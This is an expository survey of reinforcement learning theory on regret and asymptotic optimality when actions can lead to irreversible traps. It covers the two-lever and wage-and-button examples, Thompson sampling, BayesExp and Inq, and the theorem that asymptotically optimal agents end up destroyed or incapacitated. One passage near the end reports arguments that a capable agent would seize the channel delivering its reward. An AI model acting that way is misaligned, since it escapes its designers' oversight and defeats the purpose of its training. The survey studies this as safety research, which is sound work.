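# Regret and optimality criteria for environments with irreversible traps

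## Why ordinary regret cannot be guaranteed when mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. After each action, the world responds and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent tries to make its total reward over time large, but it loses some reward while it learns how the world works. Regret, the usual measure of this loss, is the reward a fully informed agent would expect to collect minus the reward the learner expects to collect. Much of the theory of learning agents consists of proofs that some algorithm keeps regret small, and those proofs only work if the learner can recover from its errors. If an error can be permanent, no algorithm can keep regret small in every world it might meet, so researchers have had to look for other definitions of success.

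### Agents, environments and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which by convention lies between 0 and 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the most general form of this setup. A policy maps the history (every action, observation and reward so far) to a probability for each possible next action. An environment maps the history and the latest action to a probability for each possible observation and reward. A single early action can therefore affect all later observations and rewards.

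Most theorems concern a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples of a state. Which state the agent is in can matter a great deal, because some states have no exit.

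The value of a policy π from a state s is the reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps away has γ^t times the weight of a reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards matter, and is 100 steps in this case. Chen and colleagues do not multiply the discounted sum of rewards by 1−γ, so their values can be as large as 1/(1−γ). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) includes this factor, so its values lie between 0 and 1 and can be read as an average reward per step.

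Kosoy also defines "trap" exactly. An action leads into a trap if the best value still available after it is lower than the best value available from the state before it, in the limit as γ approaches 1 and only the long run counts. Wrecking a spaceship meets this definition, but taking a detour does not, because the loss from a detour vanishes in the limit. Kosoy's other examples are surgery and rescue work, where a simulator may not reproduce enough of the physical world for the agent to make its fatal mistakes there first.

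### Regret and what it means to have learned

Over T steps, with both parties starting from the same initial state, regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\mathbb{E}^{*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

where the first expectation is over what happens under the best policy for the true environment and the second over what happens under the agent's own policy. The policy in the first term is the comparator. Definitions vary a little. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, replace the first term by T times the best achievable long-run average reward. Kosoy uses discounted, normalised rewards instead of a fixed T, and there the effective horizon does the work of T.

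In any single environment the best policy has zero regret, so low regret in one environment doesn't show that an agent can learn. The guarantee has to hold for the same agent in every environment of a class, without the agent being told which one it is in. Usually regret is required to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T in each environment. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. If regret is T/2, the average loss stays at half a unit per step.

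This is why theorists treat sublinear regret as the formal version of "the agent has learned". Osband and Van Roy note that any algorithm with sublinear regret eventually learns the optimal policy, and Leike and colleagues call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee on it. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses sublinear expected regret to distinguish a reasonable learning procedure from an arbitrary policy. Chen and colleagues add a practical reason. If a learner has sublinear regret over many episodes, the policy it used in a randomly chosen episode is close to optimal with high probability.

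Sublinear regret is a reasonable goal when mistakes lose little reward. The textbook case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. If one machine pays Δ less per pull than the best, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to tell them apart. Each of those pulls loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ (Chen and colleagues' bound also has a logarithmic factor). With Δ = 0.1, that is around 10 units of reward, whether the learner makes a thousand pulls or a billion. Chen and colleagues also show that a simple algorithm, which always pulls the arm whose payout could plausibly be highest, keeps worst-case regret to the order of √(AT) for A arms over T pulls, again up to logarithmic factors.

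The argument carries over to MDPs as long as the agent can return to where it was. Its regret then depends on how long returning takes. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT) for an MDP with S states and A actions over T time steps, where the diameter D is the time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap has no way out, so D is infinite and the formula gives no usable rate.

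### Two levers

Kosoy's example of the failure has two states. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while action b sends the agent to the second state, where it receives 0 for ever whatever it does. A second environment has the same structure with the two actions exchanged, and the agent starts with no indication of which environment it is in.

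*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In that paper's version, and in Osband and Van Roy's, the good lever also leads to a state the agent cannot leave. This makes no important difference, because in either version the agent learns which lever is good only by pulling one, and it cannot undo a wrong choice.

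No agent has sublinear regret in both worlds, and the proof takes three lines. Let q be the probability that the agent pulls lever a first.

1. Where a is the good lever, the comparator collects T and the agent at most qT on average, so its regret is at least (1−q)T.
2. Where b is the good lever, the agent collects at most (1−q)T on average, so its regret is at least qT.
3. These two lower bounds add up to T whatever q is, so in the worse of the two worlds regret is at least T/2.

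The proof applies however the agent chooses its actions, so it covers both a random agent and one with unlimited computing power. Running the agent for longer only increases the loss. The proof needs just two environments, and neither has to be exotic. With discounting, the agent's normalised regret is at least about 1/2 in one of them, however far ahead the agent looks.

Low regret cannot be guaranteed here only because the agent's first choice is permanent. Suppose the levers keep the same payouts but the agent can switch after a bad pull. It tries one lever and, if it gets a 0, moves to the other and stays there, so its total regret is at most 1.

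Osband and Van Roy state the result as an average. If each lever is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has expected regret below T/2, even if it knows everything about the problem except which lever is good. In this example, the average is exactly T/2 for every agent that stays with a lever once it has found it good, because ½(1−q)T + ½qT does not depend on q. Worst-case regret is slightly more informative because it does depend on q. It is smallest at q = 1/2, so the best strategy by this measure is to toss a coin.

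Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, used a pair of heaven-and-hell environments to show that no single system could do well in every environment. He thought it unfair to blame an agent too heavily for one wrong decision that it had no information to get right, and he suggested counting the wrong first move as one error instead of as T lost rewards, an early form of what is now called asymptotic optimality. Leike, in his thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), used the same pair to conclude, in terms of regret, that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable because the agent can fall into a trap it cannot recover from.

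### A wage and a button

With two unknown levers, the agent has no cautious option, so the example cannot distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. A second example adds a safe action, which the agent knows gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The agent can also press an untested button. Pressing it leads permanently to a reward of 1 per step in the good world and 0 per step in the bad world. Taking the safe action reveals nothing about the button. The prior probability that the world is good is p.

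The best policy presses at once in the good world, collecting T, and never presses in the bad world, collecting T/2. The agent's regret in each world is the best policy's total minus the agent's own.

| What the agent does | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at once | 0 | T/2 |
| Never presses | T/2 | 0 |
| Works for n steps, then presses | n/2 | (T−n)/2 |

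Rashness and caution can each lead to regret of T/2. Waiting doesn't reduce the total, because the agent learns nothing while it works and only moves regret from one column to the other. The two regrets in each row add up to T/2, so any agent has regret of at least T/4 in one of the two worlds. If the agent chooses at random when to stop working, the average of n replaces n and the sum is the same.

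A prior makes one choice better than the other but does not restore the guarantee. Weighted by the prior, pressing at once has expected regret (1−p)T/2 and refusing has pT/2, so pressing is better whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 0.9, these are 0.05T and 0.45T. An agent that maximizes expected reward will then press, accepting a one-in-ten chance of never receiving any reward again, and its expected regret will still grow in proportion to T.

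Plaut and colleagues describe the same bind in general terms. An unexplored action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. The bind is much milder when the agent can turn back. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) contains a pair of worlds in which staying put earns a reward of 1/2 per step, and searching for a better state is right in the first world but wasteful in the second. An algorithm whose regret in the first world is below T/4 must incur regret by searching in the second, but the lower bound on that regret depends on the number of states and actions and on one further parameter of the problem, and does not grow with T. With the button, an agent whose regret in the good world is below T/4 has regret above T/4 in the bad one, a loss that grows in proportion to T.

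The two losses in the table also differ in whether the agent can recover. Only pressing the button in the bad world enters a trap in Kosoy's sense, and an agent that does so loses everything at once. An agent that refuses to press in the good world loses half a unit per step, but it can still press later and collect the full reward from then on. Ordinary regret over T steps counts both losses as T/2. Anyone who thinks ruin is worse than a missed opportunity of the same size has to express that view through the rewards or a different criterion.

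### The usual ways round

Most published guarantees rely on an assumption that rules out the two examples or makes them harmless. The first approach is to assume that every mistake is reversible. Osband and Van Roy list several versions of this assumption, from the strong condition that the agent can reach any state from any other under any policy to the weaker one that some policy will always take it there. Leike and colleagues use a similar recoverability assumption to prove sublinear regret in environments far more general than MDPs. The second approach is to reset the agent. In the episodic setting of Chen and colleagues, each episode starts afresh and lasts H steps, so the agent loses at most one episode to the wrong lever before learning to avoid it. The third is to give the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact statement of which actions are forbidden or a policy already known to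 be safe. The fourth, used by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues, is to let the agent ask for help from someone who knows which lever to pull. Kosoy objects that the first two approaches are unacceptable where a single failure could kill people or destroy an expensive machine and no faithful simulator exists.

The alternative is to change the criterion by choosing a different comparator, starting the comparison at a different point, or accounting for disasters separately. Each proposal can be judged by which behaviour it favours in the examples and by whether any agent can satisfy it, in how wide a class of environments and with how much help. In the lever example, the first test is whether the wrong pull counts against the agent, given that it could not have known which lever was wrong. In the button example, it is whether the agent scores better for pressing, better for refusing, or the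 same for both. A criterion that ignores the first pull is easy to satisfy but does not penalise ruin, while no unaided agent facing two identical levers can guarantee that it will meet a criterion that forbids ruin outright.

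## Asymptotic optimality: performing well from wherever the agent ends up

Ordinary regret keeps growing after a wrong lever pull because the comparator never made that mistake. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) instead uses a comparator that, at each step, starts from the agent's whole history, mistakes included, and plays perfectly from there. The agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward converges to the comparator's.

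### Three versions of the definition

Let h_t be the agent's history before step t and μ the true environment. The gap at step t is the best value still available after that history minus the value of what the agent will actually do:

$$\Delta_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$$

Both values count only rewards from step t onwards, rescaled at every step to lie between 0 and 1. Without the rescaling, discounting alone would shrink every gap to zero and every agent would pass. There are three versions of the criterion, and each must hold in every environment of the class:

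- **Strong:** Δ_t goes to zero with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the running average (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n goes to zero with probability 1.
- **In mean:** the expected value of Δ_t goes to zero.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a two-armed bandit to distinguish strong from weak asymptotic optimality. One arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of choosing the better arm to go to 1, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of its pulls on that arm go to 1.

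Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm at all other steps. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because at every power of two, no matter how late, the next pull loses 1/3 on average and the gap is at least (1−γ)/3. A second agent pulls the worse arm at step t with probability 1/t. It makes about 14 bad pulls in the first million steps and, with probability 1, never stops making them. It is still strongly optimal, because its value is an expectation taken before it draws its next action, and the probability of a bad pull soon afterward goes to zero.

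Strong optimality implies the other two versions, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues note that both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. The weak version allows them if the fraction of time steps they occupy goes to zero, and the in-mean version if their probability at step t goes to zero. The first bandit agent is certain to make a mistake at each power of two, so it is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean.

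### The levers and the button

Every agent meets this criterion in the two-lever example. If an agent pulls the wrong lever, all policies earn 0 from then on, so its policy is as good as any other and the gap stays at zero. This holds even if the agent knew which lever was bad and pulled it anyway. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal after deliberately entering a "hell" state it cannot escape, and they think this problem is unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

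In the wage-and-button example, an agent that never presses the button fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality, because its gap in the good world is 1/2 at every step. To pass in the good world, an agent must eventually press with probability 1. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses, so such an agent also presses with probability 1 in the bad world. Pressing ruins it there, but it still passes, because it is judged only against the best it could do from where it ends up.

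The prior probability p plays no part in this argument. An agent that maximizes expected reward will refuse to press when p is below 1/2, and it then fails the criterion. If the good world has a chance of one in a million, the criterion still requires the gamble, as long as that world belongs to the class. Leike and colleagues give the general version: an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain treasure. (Cohen, Catt and Hutter turn this into a theorem about the agent's destruction, the subject of the next section.)

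However, the criterion sets no deadline. An agent that works for a thousand years and then presses satisfies it, as does one that presses at once. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues remark in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that an optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy", since no finite initial period affects whether it satisfies the criterion.

### What deterministic agents can achieve

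In finite MDPs, standard exploration methods are enough for asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter considered a far larger class, all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, and proved three negative results about deterministic agents.

No such agent is strongly optimal, for any computable discount function. The proof starts from an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A run of "down" long enough to cover a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight would lower its value from 1/2 to at most 3/8. A strongly optimal agent can only do this finitely often, so there is some time T after which it never makes such a run again. A second environment is identical until T, but after T a run of that length unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes the run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments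 and never discovers the higher reward. Its value in the second environment is at most 1/2, while a policy that completed the run would have at least 3/4. The wage-and-button example has the same structure, except that here the agent must hold the button down for a while.

No agent whose actions a program can compute can be weakly optimal. An environment can run the agent's program to work out its next action, then give a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent then earns 0 forever, while the best policy earns 1. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. They also did not consider the result fatal in practice, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent and is designed only to make it fail.

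The third result is that no weakly optimal agent exists, computable or not, if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). Half of the weight remaining at step t then lies beyond step 2t, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Finding a hidden reward may take as many steps as the agent has already taken. An agent that keeps making such searches loses a fixed share of its average value, but if it stops, it may miss the reward.

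A weakly optimal agent does exist under geometric discounting, where the horizon is constant. It keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step k it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k, choosing actions at random for about log k steps. If its current model is wrong in a way that matters, following the truly optimal policy for some fixed number of steps would expose the error. A random burst has a small but constant chance of taking those same actions, and there are infinitely many bursts, so the agent eventually drops the bad model. Exploration takes up only on the order of a hundred of the first million steps.

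No computer can run this agent on the full class, because finding the first environment that fits is not computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning a program can produce successive guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settle on the right one.

### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

A Bayesian agent weighs what it expects to gain by exploring against what it expects to lose, and can therefore explore too little to be asymptotically optimal. Hutter conjectured that AIXI, his universal Bayesian agent, was weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents all use Bayesian beliefs but explore more than those beliefs alone would justify.

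Thompson sampling starts with a prior probability for each environment in a countable class, where the environments may be random. The agent draws one environment according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is optimal in mean for any discount function. Cohen and colleagues give an intuitive explanation. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes thoroughly familiar with its best policy. The agent also draws false environments that predict higher reward, and it discovers that they are false by following their best policies.

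However, Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a world where a two-step detour gives no reward, and a class of alternatives in which the detour starts to give reward at some unknown later time. The agent can never rule out all the alternatives, so it checks the detour infinitely often. After the first step of each check, it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the policy it drew and takes the second step too. It loses at least (γ−γ²)/2 in value each time. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof covers only the in-mean version and does not settle the weak one.

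BayesExp decides when to explore by measuring the expected information gain of a plan, which is how far the agent expects its probabilities over environments to shift if it follows the plan. When the best available gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so these bursts of exploration become rarer and the agent is weakly optimal. The proof also requires the horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. A drawback of BayesExp is that it explores even the parts of the world that it knows to be unrewarding.

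In 2016, it was still an open question whether any agent could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

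At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^{2}(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where η is a constant, and with the remaining probability it maximizes expected reward. It never commits itself to finishing. To complete a three-step expedition it must choose that expedition on three separate draws, each with probability at most 1/36, so the chance of going through with it is at most one in 46,656. This looks wasteful, but an agent that bound itself to long expeditions would see its value drop every time it set out, as Thompson sampling does in the detour example.

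The proof again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. Expected gains therefore go to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. When an expedition's expected gain is close to zero, the agent can already predict its outcome. Since Inq always picks the most informative expeditions, its predictions become accurate for every plan of a given length, so the action it thinks best is close to optimal.

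The 2011 impossibility result does not apply to Inq because Inq chooses at random. In that proof, a vanishing gap meant that after some time T the agent would never again make a long run of "down", so it would never find a prize hidden behind one. For a randomised agent, a vanishing gap means only that the probability of starting such a run goes to zero. The agent can still explore for ever, like the bandit agent that errs with probability 1/t.

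### When asymptotic optimality implies low regret

An agent's shortfall against a comparator that was perfect from the start has two parts. Writing E* for the expectation when the best policy has acted from the beginning, and E^π for the expectation under the agent's own policy,

$$\mathbb{E}^{*}[V^{*}(h_t)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^{\pi}(h_t)]=\big(\mathbb{E}^{*}[V^{*}(h_t)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^{*}(h_t)]\big)+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\Delta_t]$$

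The bracket is the loss from being in a worse position than the comparator, and the last term, the only one asymptotic optimality concerns, is the loss from playing badly in that position. After a wrong lever pull, the bracket is 1 and the last term is 0.

Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the first loss goes to zero whatever the agent has done. That is, as t grows, an agent that follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one must get almost the same value from then on as if it had followed the best policy throughout. In a recoverable environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every countable class of recoverable environments.

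Recoverability can fail even when an agent can always undo a wrong turn. Suppose an agent in a maze always needs ten steps to walk back from one. With geometric discounting, it loses the same fraction of value over those ten steps whenever the wrong turn happens, so the loss never vanishes and the maze is not recoverable. If the horizon grows, the loss eventually becomes negligible. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which make the horizon grow roughly like √t. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under these weights too, but the theorem for Inq doesn't apply to them because it requires a bounded horizon.

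The converse is false. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1. An agent that pulls the bad arm at every time step that is a power of two has logarithmic regret, but it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. Where recovery is impossible, even the best policy under discounting can have linear regret, because it may take a quick reward that leads to losses after its horizon.

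### Counting the losses in finite time

None of these guarantees limits how long learning takes. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits in which one known arm gives a reward of 1−ε, one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over n steps, a Bayesian agent that is impatient enough stays with the known arm and loses εn, while Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about n/2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the losses are 1 and 50. The Bayesian agent never finds the best arm, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

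Several finite-time measures keep the comparison from the agent's own history but replace the limit by a count or a sum. The oldest, which Sham Kakade introduced in his 2003 thesis, is the sample complexity of exploration. It is the smallest number N such that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent is more than ε below optimal on at most N steps of its whole life. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, object that this number does not measure performance over a particular budget of T steps, because an agent that does well for T steps and badly afterwards gets a poor score. They propose what they call γ-regret:

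$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\gamma}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[(1-\gamma)V^{*}(s_t)-r_t\big]$$

Here V* is the unscaled discounted sum, so (1−γ)V*(s_t) is the best value achievable from the state the agent has reached, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of γ reflects how far ahead the agent can usefully look. In Liu and Su's illustration, a long chain of N low-reward states separates a poor region from a rich one, and a learner with fewer than N steps left has no reason to start crossing it.

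An agent that pulls the wrong lever has a γ-regret of 1 for the step on which it pulls and 0 for every later step. This matches Hutter's suggestion in 2000 that a wrong first move should count as one error.

| What the agent does | γ-regret in the good world | γ-regret in the bad world | Asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at once | 0 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Works for n steps, then presses | n/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
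| Never presses | T/2 | 0 | No |

Pressing in the bad world adds T/2 to ordinary regret but only half a unit under the finite-time measure, however long the agent then goes without reward. The finite-time measure therefore favours the gamble, as asymptotic optimality does, and also penalises delay.

In exchange, guarantees become possible in any finite MDP, with or without traps. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) sums the gaps V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) along the agent's path, which equals γ-regret up to scale and a constant. Expressed as γ-regret, its upper bound is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)) for S states and A actions, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the horizon 1/(1−γ) instead of the diameter D, which made the earlier bound useless for traps. It therefore worsens as γ approaches 1.

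UCBVI-γ is an optimistic algorithm and starts by assigning every action the highest possible value. It estimates the transition probabilities from what it observes, uses them to update its value estimates, and adds a bonus to each that shrinks as the agent gains experience of the action. It then takes the action with the highest total. Such an agent will press the button, because its estimate for the wage falls as it works, while its estimate for the button stays at the maximum until it tries it. The guarantee's stated rate also applies only after a long time, about 5 × 10¹³ steps with 50 states, two actions and γ = 0.99, leaving out constants and logarithms.

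He and colleagues admit that an agent may get stuck in bad states during its first few steps and that their bound is then "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned". They call this a fundamental limitation of learning online in discounted MDPs. One alternative is to judge a policy from the initial state distribution instead of along the agent's path. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) does this, but its learner has a reset action that returns it to the start.

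Episodic regret, a related case, compares the best value from each episode's starting state with the value of the agent's policy from the same state. If every episode starts afresh, this is ordinary regret and counts every loss. If damage carries over, the regret of later episodes leaves it out. When a robot breaks an arm in its third episode, for example, it is compared from the fourth onwards with the best one-armed policy. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes a milder version of this problem, in which a simulated agent chases a new target speed and falls over as a result. With resets it would only have received a penalty, but without them it can hardly act or learn after the fall.

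### Judging an agent on the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make the fullest case for comparing an agent with alternatives that start from its own history. In their view, the real world does not offer resets or return an agent to a state it has left, so nobody can estimate how much reward the agent would have earned by acting differently from the start. Each history the agent reaches amounts to a new environment, and a good learner adapts well to the environments it finds itself in. An ideal sequence of actions that the agent had no way of finding is a poor standard for judging how well it learns.

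Their own measure, deviation regret, belongs to this family because of where it starts the comparison, but it uses a weaker comparator. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing whatever it chooses by one fixed policy. With G_t as the discounted reward over the next H steps, the regret for not having made the change is

$$\rho(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid h_t,\ \phi\text{ applied}]-\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid h_t]\Big)$$

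An agent is "hindsight rational" if this quantity goes to zero for every deviation in a chosen set. The agent is therefore compared with the best policy in that set, which may be far from optimal. After a wrong lever pull no deviation helps, so the regret goes to zero, as under asymptotic optimality. In the good world, an agent that never presses the button fails if the set contains the policy "press", but passes if every policy in the set keeps to the wage.

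The defence works well for the two levers, because the agent had no information about which lever was good and can now control only what it does next. It is less convincing for an agent that had been warned, since own-history comparison penalises avoidable ruin no more than bad luck. It also does not justify the gamble on the button. An agent making the best of its situation has to act on what it knows, and with p = 0.1 that means keeping its wage. Asymptotic optimality and γ-regret do not penalise the agent for its past, but they create pressure to press the button because they still compare its future with that of a policy that knows which world it is in.

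Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret cannot rank agents, because two agents in the same environment reach different histories and so face different comparisons. An agent that has fallen into a trap can have a deviation regret close to zero, while an agent that avoided the trap and is still learning has a higher one. They recommend deviation regret for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, but accept that benchmarks may still have to rank agents by expected reward.

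## Why asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to try untested actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that this requirement extends to every neglected sequence of actions when the class of possible environments includes all those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, because some environment in that class gives the maximum reward for trying the sequence. Their 2020 paper, revised for a journal in 2021, proves that the resulting exploration destroys or incapacitates the agent with probability 1, given one assumption about the true environment.

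Most theory rules out traps by assuming that environments are ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state. One reason for the assumption, according to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is that without it an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal. Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in other environments. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, so it is more surprising that agents that meet it also end up destroyed or incapacitated.

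### What the theorem states

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call their assumption No Heaven. With μ again the true environment, it requires that

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)<1\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

The agent's expected future reward eventually stays some margin below the maximum that any environment could offer.

The theorem concerns events, and an event E can be anything that might be true of the agent's whole history. Destruction could be the event that, from some step on, the agent receives empty observations and no reward. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a recognisable situation, a plan, a number of steps k and a fixed probability ε above zero such that:

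- the situation keeps recurring for ever, and
- each time it recurs, following the plan for k steps brings about E with probability at least ε.

A program must be able to recognise the situation from the history and carry out the plan. For example, a robot's rounds might take it past an unfenced cliff. The situation is being at the edge, the plan is to drive forward for five steps, and ε might be 0.9.

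For a strongly optimal agent in an environment that satisfies No Heaven, every event that remains accessible infinitely often will eventually happen, with probability 1. The robot either drives over the cliff or stops having the opportunity. The same is true of harmless events, so a robot that keeps passing a bell will eventually ring it a thousand times in a row. Like the optimality criterion, the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

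### Why the agent has to try everything

Most of the argument goes into proving the paper's Try Everything Lemma. It states that, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction and is easiest to follow for a one-step plan.

1. Suppose there is a positive probability that the agent takes some action in situation C exactly seven times and then never again, although C keeps recurring.
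2. Construct a second environment, ν, with the same probabilities as μ until the agent takes the action in C for the eighth time. From that step on, every reward in ν is 1.
3. A program can compute ν, because it needs only the program for μ and a counter. So ν belongs to the class, and the agent must do well there too.
4. As long as the agent holds back, ν and μ look identical to it and it behaves the same way in both. By No Heaven, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
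5. In ν, however, the best available value is 1 every time C recurs, because heaven is one action away. The gap between the best value and the agent's own does not go to zero, so the agent is not strongly optimal in ν.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. Once the agent is known to complete the first m−1 steps infinitely often, the same construction applies to step m, because an agent that always turned back before that step would be one action short of a possible heaven every time. The plan therefore need not look attractive at the start, and discounting doesn't protect even a very impatient agent.

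If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, and each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε. The probability that it survives N attempts is therefore at most (1−ε)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, this bound falls below 1% after 459 attempts. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) summarise the result in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* as a requirement to try every possible sequence of actions, even those that destroy the agent.

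Suppose the good lever in the two-lever example gives a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 1, and the agent happens to pull it first. The bad lever is still available. If the class contained only the two original worlds, the agent would now know which one it was in and could keep pulling the good lever forever. But the class of all computable environments also includes one where the bad lever starts giving a reward of 1 per step forever after step one million, and others where this change happens at each later step. A strongly optimal agent can't ignore all of these environments, so with probability 1 it eventually pulls the bad lever and gets no reward from then on.

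One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he didn't know for sure and might be missing a great deal.

### How much the No Heaven assumption excludes

If the good lever gives a reward of exactly 1, the theorem no longer applies, because the agent is already in heaven and no untried action could be better. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how the true environment's rewards compare with the highest reward any environment in the class could give. Noise that keeps the long-run average at 0.99 is enough to satisfy it, so the assumption is mild for most tasks.

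It could still fail. Ebtekar and Cohen cite arguments that a sufficiently capable agent would take over the channel that delivers its reward, and an agent that could hold its reward at 1 forever would have found a heaven. This exception would be little comfort to a designer who relied on it to prevent exploration, because the agent would have reached it by taking over its reward channel. Their own proposal sets the true rewards near the top of the range that the agent considers possible, so that it has little to gain from a novel gamble and much to lose. But their agent gives up asymptotic optimality and leaves exploration to a mentor.

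The assumption that a heaven is accessible may not matter for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything whether or not one is accessible.

### Whether "incapacitated" is the right word

Under the theorem, an agent can escape destruction if destruction becomes inaccessible, which the paper's title calls incapacitation. The name fits if the robot at the cliff has lost its wheels, but destruction can also become inaccessible to a robot in perfect working order. Someone might put up a fence, or the danger might keep shrinking, so that successive visits to the edge carry risks of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These risks add up to 1/2, so the robot has at least an even chance of surviving them all. They also eventually fall below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction by this route is not accessible infinitely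 often.

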